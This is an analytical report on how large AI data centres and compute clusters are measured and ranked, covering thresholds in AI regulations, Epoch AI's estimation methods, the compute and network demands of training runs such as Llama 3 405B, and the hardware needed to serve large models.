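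A megawatt threshold makes sense in a rule meant to protect the grid, because a transformer overloads at the same number of megawatts whether the customer is training a model or melting steel. More efficient chips give FERC no reason to lower its 50-megawatt threshold. Trump's order is harder to defend on this point, because it uses power to identify important AI projects. A 90-megawatt site built in 2028 could have more than twice the computing power of a 100-megawatt site built in 2025, yet only the older one would have qualified.

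Fixed megawatt thresholds will still catch the largest facilities, because those have grown much faster than chip efficiency has improved. At the rates Pilz and colleagues found, the leading system's power needs nearly double each year. But such thresholds increasingly miss mid-sized sites full of new chips. A regulator who cared about computing power could ask every site above, say, 20 megawatts for the number and type of its chips. Texas already collects details of backup generators from large customers and keeps sensitive information confidential, so the extra question would add little work. However, the grid operator has no use for the answer, so a different agency would have to want it.

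## How researchers and companies count the largest facilities

No public register lists the world's AI data centres, so researchers estimate their sizes from announcements, permits and satellite images. They must also decide which facilities are large enough to include. One dataset uses a threshold that rises as the leading system grows, while another uses a roughly fixed number of megawatts. Companies use looser units, such as the "100,000-GPU cluster" and the "gigawatt campus".

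### One per cent of the leader

Pilz and colleagues require a system to be on a single campus, to have had when it opened at least 1% of the leading system's performance, and to use suitable chips. They accept any chip in an existing dataset of AI hardware. For other chips, they look for low-precision arithmetic, circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, fast memory and evidence that someone has trained a notable model on them. For the 1% test, they use each system's highest dense peak speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits.

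They considered other ways to define a system's boundary. Requiring a single building would have excluded well-connected chips spread over several buildings. A maximum distance of 2 or 5 miles would have required exact locations, which they lacked for most systems. Including any set of chips that could train a large model together would have required details of the networks between sites, which companies almost never publish. The campus rule avoids these problems but misses training runs that span several campuses, which Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reportedly done.

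To find systems, the researchers ran automated Google searches covering successive 12-day periods from 2019 to early 2025. A language model extracted names and chip counts from the results. More than 20,000 websites yielded about 2,500 possible systems, which the researchers checked by hand. They also used company announcements and the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers. After removing duplicates, planned systems and doubtful cases, they analysed the remaining 470.

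The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about 43% of Meta's chips, less than 4% of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's chips. Companies have little reason to publicise every system, and some prefer to withhold details from competitors.

Missing the leading system would be worse than missing a small one, because the threshold for all the others depends on the leader's size. Pilz and colleagues list a Meta system with 24,576 H100s as the leader in June 2024. The research group Epoch AI now estimates that a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, had 80,000 H100-equivalents by August 2024. Using that site as the leader would have more than tripled the threshold.

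### Growth and the forecast for 2030

Pilz and colleagues measured growth using the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. The first column of the table shows the yearly growth rates they found. The third projects Colossus, the leader in March 2025, forward at those rates to the end of November 2026. The fourth shows the largest facility at that time, Colossus 2, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

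| | Yearly growth | Colossus, March 2025 | Trend for November 2026 | Colossus 2, November 2026 | Forecast for June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit (FLOP/s) | 2.5× | 2 × 10^20 | 1 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^22 |
| Chips | 1.6× | 200,000 | 455,000 | 580,000 | 2 million |
| Power, whole facility | 2.0× | 300 MW | 1 GW | 1.5–1.9 GW | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | $7 billion | $22 billion | $32 billion | $200 billion |

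The figures for Colossus 2 follow from Epoch AI's estimates of its computing power and IT load. It is about 50% faster than expected from the trend. It also uses more power for its speed than expected, since at the long-run rate of improvement in chip efficiency, a facility this fast would need less than 1.5 gigawatts.

Growth appears to have accelerated in Epoch AI's own data. Since August 2024, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, compared with every nine months in the older dataset. But this trend rests on only ten record-setting estimates. When Epoch AI varied them at random within their likely errors, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, a range that includes the older rate of 2.5-fold.

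The record for IT load has doubled every ten months. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 megawatts of IT load in 2028. That would keep up with the forecast until then, but reaching 9 gigawatts in 2030 would require a site more than three times as large.

Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint and companies to respond by spreading training over several sites. A definition limited to a single campus would then understate how much compute the largest developers can use for training.

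### Epoch AI's count of data centres

Epoch AI now keeps a separate database of data centres. At the end of November 2026 it covered 99 sites with a combined IT load of 15.7 gigawatts. A site can include several buildings if they share a hardware owner or operator and are generally less than 10 kilometres apart. The buildings need not be networked, so this definition is looser than the one for AI supercomputers.

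The database's threshold is roughly fixed at 100 megawatts of IT load at full size, and is lower outside the United States. It includes planned sites only if construction has started and completion is reasonably likely.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the researchers estimate a site's size:

1. They learn of a site from news reports, company announcements, other databases or social media, and then locate it on satellite images. Large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.
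2. They look for permits. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which often states how many generators it has and how powerful they are.
3. They compare these with company documents, which sometimes give the number of chips.
4. If they don't know the number of chips, they estimate the IT load from the cooling equipment, and then the number of chips from the IT load.

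The fourth step uses two formulas:

IT load = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT load / power per chip, including its share of other computing equipment

The overhead in the first formula accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. To apply the second formula, the researchers must infer which chips the site uses from what its owner was buying at the time. They then convert the chip count into H100-equivalents based on each chip's dense 8-bit speed.

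At a Google site in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. But the model can be badly wrong if someone misidentifies the equipment. It first gave 1.5 gigawatts for a single building at Fairwater in Wisconsin because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

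### How much the count covers, and how accurate it is

Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in 2026 that Epoch AI had located 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. This statement appears to combine figures from two dates. When Epoch AI's database launched in late 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then, a share Epoch AI rounded to 15%. The 20.2 million is a later estimate of all sales through 2025, and it counts H100-equivalents, not physical chips.

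On 31 March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 26% of the world's AI computing power, or 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. By 3 December its estimate had risen to 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Many of the missing chips may be in sites below 100 megawatts, which are harder to find.

It is easier to find out who owns the chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to particular companies, about three times as many as it had located in March.

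Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT load estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the computing power of record-setting sites, the factor is 1.3, and opening dates should be within three months. For other sites, the factor is 1.5, and opening dates should be within six months.

Estimating a site's computing power from its electrical power can introduce larger errors. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a revision in November 2026 cut the estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, while the estimate of its IT load fell only from 199 megawatts to 197. The researchers had assumed that the site used only one model of Huawei chip, but now think it has a mix that includes many slower ones.

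Projections are even less certain. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when a data centre in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Meta's Hyperion would bring the size of the largest site back to its trend. In October, it cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million, about half the trend value for late 2027.

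The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also concludes that permits and company publications are not enough by themselves. It builds on Epoch AI's database, so it isn't an independent check on these numbers.

### Racks, clusters and gigawatts

NVIDIA's basic unit for large sites is the NVL72, its 72-chip rack. A rack of GB200s or GB300s is equivalent to about 182 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. In NVIDIA's reference design, eight racks form a repeatable block of 576 chips, or about 1,460 H100-equivalents. Customers build larger clusters by connecting more blocks.

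Product names make it easy to miscount chips. A "GB200" is a board with two GPUs, so an NVL72 rack with 36 boards has 72 GPUs. Epoch AI finds that people who write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs. But heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* counts the 400,000 GB200s planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, as 800,000 GPUs.

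Power use shows that the lower number is right. Epoch AI estimates that the finished site has an IT load of 824 megawatts. With 800,000 GPUs, the site would have only 1,030 watts for each GPU and its share of the servers and network, but a GB300 alone can draw up to 1,400 watts.

The phrase "100,000-GPU cluster" is also ambiguous because it doesn't specify the type of chip or whether the chips are all in one place. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic was using a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in an "AI data center" spread over three states.

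"Gigawatt" labels often refer to a site's future capacity. In September 2025, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) called the site the world's first gigawatt data centre. Its first chips started running about a month later, with an IT load of 239 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, was the first to pass a gigawatt of IT load, in October 2026. If cooling and other overheads count, it probably passed a gigawatt in March 2026. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that SemiAnalysis ranked New Carlisle only fourth in the race to a gigawatt.

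Some industry counts include projects that may never be built. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) tracks proposals above 100 megawatts and reports that North America had 64% of the power proposed in the first half of 2026, down from 80% in 2025. Epoch AI's threshold is also about 100 megawatts, but its database includes projects only after construction begins.

### Three of the largest sites

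Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene and New Carlisle are the three largest sites in Epoch AI's data, by either computing power or IT load. OpenAI uses Oracle's chips at Abilene, and Anthropic uses Amazon's chips at New Carlisle.

| | Colossus 2 | Stargate Abilene | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips running | 580,000 (NVIDIA) | 400,000 (NVIDIA) | 1.1–1.4 million (Amazon) |
| H100-equivalents running | 1,475,000 | 1,019,000 | 818,000 |
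| IT load running | 1,246 MW | 824 MW | 1,037 MW |
| Under construction | 350,000 H100-equivalents, 285 MW | None for OpenAI | 930,000 H100-equivalents, 890 MW |
| Announced or projected full size | 1.5 GW of IT load (projected) | 1.2 GW (announced) | 2.2 GW (announced) |

The ranking depends on the unit. New Carlisle has the most chips but the fewest H100-equivalents, because its Trainium2 chips are slower than H100s. It has a larger IT load than Abilene but about 20% less computing power.

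A SpaceX filing describes the first 440,000 chips at Colossus 2, and the number of remaining chips is estimated from Epoch AI's figure for the site's computing power. The construction figures assume that the site will reach 1.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2027, as Epoch AI projected in August.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists the site at its full planned computing power in November 2026. The site has eight buildings, each with about 700 racks of chips. The announced 1.2 gigawatts covers the whole facility, including cooling, so it is consistent with an IT load of 824 megawatts.

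According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took over an adjacent 900-megawatt site. Epoch AI lists Microsoft's part separately, but a definition based only on a contiguous campus might count the two as one facility.

A second Stargate site, 20 kilometres away, had no computing equipment running in July 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that it will eventually have 3.6 million H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as Colossus 2 has now. A ranking by planned size could therefore put this site above every facility in the table before it starts operating.

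The number of chips is the least certain figure for New Carlisle. Amazon said in October 2025 that about 500,000 were running, and Epoch AI matched that count to seven buildings with 300,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, the site would now have almost 1.4 million chips, or fewer if the newest buildings use a faster model. In *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, Epoch AI expects another 14 buildings to open in 2028.

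The same site shows why a description of a facility as "operational" needs a date and a power figure. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) described the campus as fully operational in October 2025, when Epoch AI put its IT load at 398 megawatts. The article put the campus's eventual power use at 2.2 gigawatts.

### A moving threshold or a fixed one

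As facilities grow, a fixed threshold no longer singles out the largest ones. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents was half the size of the largest site in March 2025, but only 7% of the size of the largest in November 2026. In Epoch AI's June 2026 data, about 25 sites had more than 101,000 H100-equivalents, which at 16-bit precision is roughly the 10^20 operations per second in Biden's reporting order. Some of these sites may contain several separate clusters, but a threshold that perhaps no system met in 2023 would now apply to many.

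The 1% threshold has risen from 2,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025 to about 14,750, roughly the compute in ten of NVIDIA's eight-rack blocks. Facilities above it are still large for their time, and the threshold can change without anyone having to agree on a new number.

However, a facility can fall below a moving threshold without changing. JUPITER, the German supercomputer on which the EU based its gigafactory sizes, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6% of Colossus 2. It would drop below 1% once the largest facility passed 2.4 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's projections suggest could happen around the start of 2028. Public systems are especially likely to fall below the threshold, because Pilz and colleagues found that the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year while companies' systems grew 2.7-fold.

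Pilz and colleagues avoid this problem by testing each system only when it opens. That is sensible for a history of supercomputers, but a law that did the same would require the operator of a cluster of 5,000 H100s that opened in March 2025 to report indefinitely, while exempting the operator of an identical cluster that opened in December 2026.

Even if everyone agreed that Colossus 2 was the leader, an error of a factor of 1.3 in either direction in its estimated size could put the 1% threshold anywhere from 11,300 to 19,200 H100-equivalents. An operator with 15,000 H100-equivalents would then be unable to tell whether the law applied to it.

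A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing an absolute number each year, calculated from the latest estimate of the leader. Operators would know their duties in advance, and later revisions to the estimate would not change them retroactively. The EU did something similar for one tender when it turned "three to four times" its largest AI factory into fixed minimums.

A fixed threshold in megawatts is a compromise, because the computing power it represents rises as chips improve. At the ratio in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, which describes the original Colossus after an expansion, 100 megawatts of IT load supports about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The same load supports 124,000 at Abilene and should support about 259,000 at the second Stargate site. The threshold does not depend on the size of anyone else's data centre, although the computing power it represents has risen much more slowly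 than the record.

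## What a large training run requires of a facility

Whether a facility can train a model depends on how much computation the model takes and how well thousands of chips can share the work, so a facility's place in a ranking does not show what it could train. AI companies now publish little about either factor, and one of the best-documented large runs is still Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, a 2024 language model with 405 billion parameters.

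### Llama 3 405B

Developers break training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They estimate the computation with a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and then only that fraction counts. Llama 3 405B uses all of them, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

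6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the EU's threshold for models.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used up to 16,384 H100s at once, in a cluster of about 24,000. Each chip delivered about 400 trillion operations per second, a utilisation of 41%. The time formula gives a run of 67 days without interruptions. The chips did useful work more than 90% of the time, so interruptions would have added about a week at most.

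Meta used 16,384 chips to train a model well above the EU's training-compute threshold. The chips had a combined 16-bit peak of 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, a sixth of the cluster threshold in Biden's reporting order.

The run also placed demands on storage and the power grid that chip counts don't measure. Meta's storage system held 240 petabytes on 7,500 servers, partly because the chips regularly saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state from which training can restart. When all the chips paused together, the site's power draw could change instantly by tens of megawatts, which strained the grid.

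### How developers split a model across chips

At 16 bits each, Llama 3's parameters take up 810 gigabytes, more than ten H100s can hold. Training needs several times as much memory for intermediate results, so developers have to split a model this large across many GPUs even if they don't need to train it quickly.

They can split the work in several ways that place very different demands on the network. The last column follows *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the network software behind Meta's later Llama 4 models.

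| Split | What each group of chips gets | What it sends | Can chips calculate meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By data | A copy of the model and its own share of the text | Suggested adjustments to all parameters, once per step | Mostly |
| By layer | A few of the model's layers | Intermediate results, to the groups with the next and previous layers | Partly |
| By expert | Some of the model's specialised parts | Individual tokens, to whichever chips hold the right experts, and back | Partly |
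| Within a layer | A slice of each layer | Partial results, several times per layer | Hardly |

Meta combined three of these for most of the run:

1. It split each layer among the eight chips of one server, where the connections are fastest.
2. It spread the 126 layers over 16 servers, so 128 chips held one copy of the model.
3. It ran 128 copies on different text, which accounts for all 16,384 chips.
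4. After each step, the copies pooled their suggested adjustments, known as gradients, and all made the same change to their parameters.

Each training step processed about 16 million tokens and took about six seconds. For very long texts, Meta also divided each text among 16 groups of chips, which left enough chips for only eight copies of the model.

Unlike Llama 3 405B, models such as Llama 4 have experts that can be distributed across chips. A small component routes each token to a few experts, so any chip may have to send data to any other in its group.

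Meta built its network around these differences. All 3,072 chips in a section of the cluster could communicate at full speed. The links between sections had one-seventh of the capacity needed for full-speed communication, which was acceptable because most of the traffic there came from splitting the training data among chips.

### Why twice the chips give less than twice the speed

Each chip delivered 430 trillion operations per second when Meta used 8,192 of them, but only 400 trillion when it used 16,384. Doubling the number of chips therefore raised total speed by 86%.

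*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the drop to batch size, the amount of text in one step. Meta kept the batch at 16 million tokens, so with twice as many copies of the model, each copy got 16 sequences of text per step instead of 32. With less to do, servers spend a larger share of their time waiting. The server with the last layers cannot start until the first sequence has passed through the other 15, and the server with the first layers runs out of new sequences before the others finish. The paper gives a formula for this:

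waiting time / working time = (stages − 1) / (V × M)

There are 16 stages, M is the number of pieces into which a copy of the model divides its text, and V is the number of separate blocks of layers each stage holds. If V is 8 and each sequence is one piece, waiting equals 6% of working time with 32 sequences and 12% with 16, which accounts for most of the slowdown.

Spreading the same batch over 98,304 chips would leave each copy of the model with two or three sequences, and the chips would spend 60–95% as much time waiting as working. A developer can use bigger batches, but beyond a certain size the extra text barely improves each adjustment to the model. The developer can instead train a bigger model, which uses more chips per copy. Very large clusters are therefore more useful for training very large models than for training existing ones faster.

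The distance between chips also affects how quickly they can communicate. Si and colleagues found that a message to a nearby rack took seven times as long to arrive as one between chips in the same rack, and a message to another building took 30 times as long. They cut the time for each Llama 4 training step by up to 12% by replacing NVIDIA's communication software with their own, so two clusters with the same chips can differ noticeably in speed because of software alone.

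### Failures at 16,000 and 100,000 chips

The chips wait for each other at every step, so one failure can stop them all. During 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, including 47 it had planned for work such as software upgrades. The table compares the 419 unplanned interruptions with those in a later Meta run on about 32,000 chips, described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

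| Cause | Llama 3 405B | Later run |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty chip | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| Chip's main memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Devices on the server's internal connections | Negligible | 122 (18%) |
| Other or unknown | 78 (19%) | 225 (33%) |
| Total | 419 | 678 |

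Some faults are hard to find because the chip keeps running but produces wrong results. In the later run, 37 interruptions involved numerical errors, which engineers traced to seven servers. Some investigations took days.

Llama 3's record allows an estimate for larger clusters. An unexpected interruption occurred every 3.1 hours on average:

16,384 chips × 3.1 hours ≈ 50,700 chip-hours per failure

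50,700 / 100,000 chips ≈ 0.51 hours, or 30 minutes

At this rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have 47 failures a day, even though each chip would run for almost six years between failures.

Meta's later run, on 32,000 chips, had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3. At that lower rate, a run on 100,000 chips, with eight per server, would be interrupted about every 50 minutes. Yet Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at that size. They base this on production data but do not explain why the rate per server would be almost three times that of their own run.

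Restarting also takes longer on a larger cluster. Reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The whole restart took up to ten minutes, so with a failure every 18 minutes, the chips would do useful work only 44% of the time. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then do only about 40% more useful work than one of 32,000.

When a chip fails, Salpekar and colleagues restart only the copy of the model that uses it, while the other copies keep training. The restarted copy fetches the current parameters from a healthy one and skips one training step, after which it matches the others. They tested this on 98,304 H100s, divided into 12 copies of 8,192 chips, and calculated that the share of time spent on useful work would rise to 80%.

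| Basis for the failure rate | Time between failures, 100,000 chips | Useful time, full restart | Useful time, one copy restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 30 minutes | 67% | 88% |
| Meta's 32,000-chip run | 50 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| Salpekar and colleagues' estimate | 18 minutes | 44% | 80% |

The last column assumes that each failure stalls the whole cluster for three minutes. In the test, the stalls totaled nearly five minutes, about three when the copy failed and 100 seconds when it rejoined. Stalls of that length would lower useful time in the bottom row from 80% to about 72%. The 80% is still plausible because two software problems caused half of the first stall, and the engineers have found solutions to both.

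It is less certain that models trained this way turn out equally well, because the full-scale test was short and the evidence on quality comes from much smaller models trained on 256 chips. *Collective Communication for Distributed LLM Systems* (2026), a survey, still treats coordinating such partial restarts as an unsolved problem.

### Training across buildings and campuses

The 98,304 chips were in four buildings. Meta connects nearby buildings into one network, and Si and colleagues write that clusters above 100,000 chips often need more than one building. Each copy of the model stays inside a building, so only the gradients travel between buildings.

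The same approach could work over longer distances. Suppose Meta had trained Llama 3 405B at two sites with 8,192 chips each. After every step, each site would send the other one number per parameter, or 810 gigabytes at 16 bits. To do this within the six seconds of a step, the sites would need a link of:

810 × 10^9 bytes × 8 bits / 6 seconds ≈ 1.1 terabits per second

Meta summed gradients in 32-bit precision, which would double this to 2.2 terabits. Six 400-gigabit connections would be enough, and each of the 16,384 chips had one. The delay would hardly matter, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about five milliseconds.

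Splitting each layer between the two sites would be far too slow. It takes roughly four exchanges per layer, or about 500 per sequence. At five milliseconds each, the chips would wait 2.5 seconds per sequence, or 40 seconds for the 16 sequences that each copy of the model has to process in a six-second step.

There is less public evidence for training across distant campuses than across neighbouring buildings, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI have not published details comparable to Meta's. Developers have reason to spread out because of the power limits that Pilz and colleagues expect, and also because of limits on how long a run can usefully last. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic, since a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. To use more compute within that time, developers need more chips, which they may have to find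 at several sites.

### Reinforcement learning

Llama 3's run was pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now put much more computation than they used to into reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. The model attempts many tasks, such as mathematics problems, and a program or another model scores the attempts. The developer then adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

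Much of this work is generating text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations if the developer trains on every attempt once. It takes a larger share of the time because chips generate text inefficiently. At 10% utilisation for generation and 40% for training, generation takes 57% of the chips' time. If the developer discards half of the attempts, generation takes 73%.

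These utilisation figures are illustrative, but the gap is realistic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. In their appendix, the range for reinforcement learning is lower, at 1–10%.

Generation can be split among separate groups of chips instead of running on one big cluster. Each attempt is independent, so any group that can hold the model can work alone. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, 16 H100s are enough. Each group sends back text, which is only a few megabytes per million tokens, and receives updated parameters from time to time. A link of 25 gigabits per second could deliver a full set of parameters in a little over four minutes.

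Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5, because it focused on the stages after pre-training. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend of earlier GPT models. A developer can therefore improve its best model substantially without a larger pre-training cluster.

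### What this means for rules about buildings and networks

Meta's test is an example of the gap left by the single-data-centre rule in Biden's order. If the 98,304 chips were spread evenly across the four buildings, each building had about 24,600, with a peak of 4.9 × 10^19 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. That is about half the threshold, but the combined peak of the four buildings was almost twice it.

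A minimum network speed can fail in a similar way. In the two-site example, the link provides at most 0.3 gigabits per second for each chip at a site, compared with 400 inside the cluster. A rule that required fast connections for every chip would treat the sites as separate. The link speed needed depends on model size and step length, so doubling the number of chips at each site would not change it. Some training methods exchange updates only once every hundred steps or more, which would reduce the speed needed in the example to 11–22 gigabits per second, below even the 25-gigabit limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

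Another test in the draft is whether machines are networked to work on a job together. It would cover these sites, but also hundreds of 16-chip groups generating text for reinforcement learning. Inspectors cannot see from outside a building which jobs its chips are sharing.

For pre-training, a two-part definition would be more practical. Each copy of a very large model still needs thousands of closely connected chips, 8,192 in Meta's test. A regulator could therefore set a fairly low minimum size for each site, then add up the chips at all the sites above it that one developer uses. This would not miss a cluster merely because its owner built four halls instead of one, but it would miss small sites that only generate text and would count some chips that only serve users.

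### How much computation leading models take

Outside estimates of training compute vary in quality. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but labels the first estimate "low-precision" and the second "speculative". Its estimates based on test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest run it knows of is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

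All these models are at least a year old. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Projecting Grok 4's training compute forward at that rate gives about 5 × 10^27 FLOP for December 2026. Colossus 2, the largest data centre, could complete a run of that size in about 100 days at 40% utilisation.

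Estimates of the hardware companies use suggest a lower figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about half of them for research and training. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. If that share still held, the final runs would have used an average of about 84,000 H100-equivalents, which can perform about 10^27 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. This is only a rough check, because OpenAI has added chips since then and may have split the total among several models.

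A reasonable range for training a leading model in late 2026 is 10^27 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, with more confidence in the lower end.

### Whether 25,000, 75,000 or 100,000 H100s are enough

The table shows how long clusters of actual H100s would need at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Training in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would halve the times, and failures would lengthen them.

| Chips | Llama 3 405B | Grok 4 | 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
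|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 44 days | 19 months | 3.2 years | 16 years |
| 75,000 | 15 days | 6.4 months | 13 months | 5.3 years |
| 100,000 | 11 days | 4.8 months | 9.6 months | 4 years |

A facility with 25,000 H100s is too small to train a leading model in late 2026. In nine months it could perform 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or 4.7 × 10^26 in 8-bit. Even the higher figure only roughly matches the compute used to train Grok 4.

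The Council of the EU's view that AI factories of this size suit mainly "middle-range" models was fair in January 2026 and still is. It would have been wrong two years earlier, when Meta trained one of the world's largest models on a cluster of 24,000 GPUs. AI factories also share their capacity among many users. A developer using a quarter of the machine for nine months could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5.

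With 75,000 or 100,000 H100s, a developer could train a model at the bottom of the late-2026 range in five to six and a half months if 8-bit arithmetic worked well. Neither cluster could train a model at the top of the range in a reasonable time. The Council's figure of at least three to four times the largest AI factory therefore looks like a bare minimum for late 2026.

A gigafactory that the EU's index rates at 100,000 H100-equivalents could be slower than the table suggests. If it reached that rating with 22,000 GB300s, it would need 17 months to perform 10^27 FLOP at 16 bits and almost nine months at 8 bits.

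Better training methods let smaller facilities train more capable models. If the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold each year, a model as good as Grok 4 would now take about 10^26 FLOP, or four months on 25,000 H100s. A European developer could therefore use an AI factory to train a model about a year and a half behind the leaders.

To catch up, a developer would need chips for experiments, for producing training data and for models it never releases, as well as for the final training run. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up only 12% of research computing costs at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its rival MiniMax, even though both could learn from the leaders. A developer that devoted all of a gigafactory's chips to one model for nine months would need to rent capacity elsewhere for the rest of this work.

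## What serving a large model requires of a facility

A developer can run a finished model on a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it, but serving everyone who wants to use it can take more chips than training did. Regulators who want to cover serving therefore have to decide whether to include every running copy of a model or only the large facilities that meet public demand.

### The smallest unit that can run a model

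Chips need enough memory to hold all of a model's parameters:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 of them, not counting working memory.

The table also applies the formula to two Chinese models. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 0528*. The figures for the much larger Kimi K3 come from *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026).

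| Model | Bits per parameter | Memory for parameters | Minimum H100s | Minimum GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 8 | 671 GB | 9 | 3 |
| One trillion parameters | 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 4 |
| One trillion parameters | 4 | 500 GB | 7 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 4.25 | 1,488 GB | 19 | 6 |

H100s usually come in servers of eight, so an operator who needs nine will probably use 16. The cloud company CoreWeave tested DeepSeek R1 on 16 H100s and on four GB300s.

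Compression can decide whether a model fits under a memory limit. At 4.25 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 is too large for the 1,280 gigabytes that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows an unmonitored cluster. NVIDIA's Rubin chips support a 3.125-bit format, which would shrink the model to 1,094 gigabytes.

### Reading the prompt and writing the reply

Serving has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once. They use each parameter they fetch from memory for many tokens, so their arithmetic speed usually limits how fast prefill runs.

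In the second stage, decode, the model generates its reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. With a single user, a chip fetches each parameter from memory, uses it for one token and must fetch it again for the next, so most of its arithmetic hardware sits idle waiting for data.

Operators reduce this waste by batching, which means writing replies for many users at once so that each fetch serves all of them. An H100 can perform about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Each 8-bit parameter occupies one byte and takes part in two operations per token, so arithmetic and memory are in balance at:

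590 / 2 ≈ 295 tokens per fetch

Larger batches produce more tokens per chip, but each user waits longer for the next token. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes one configuration in which raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a chip's total output from 5,900 to 200.

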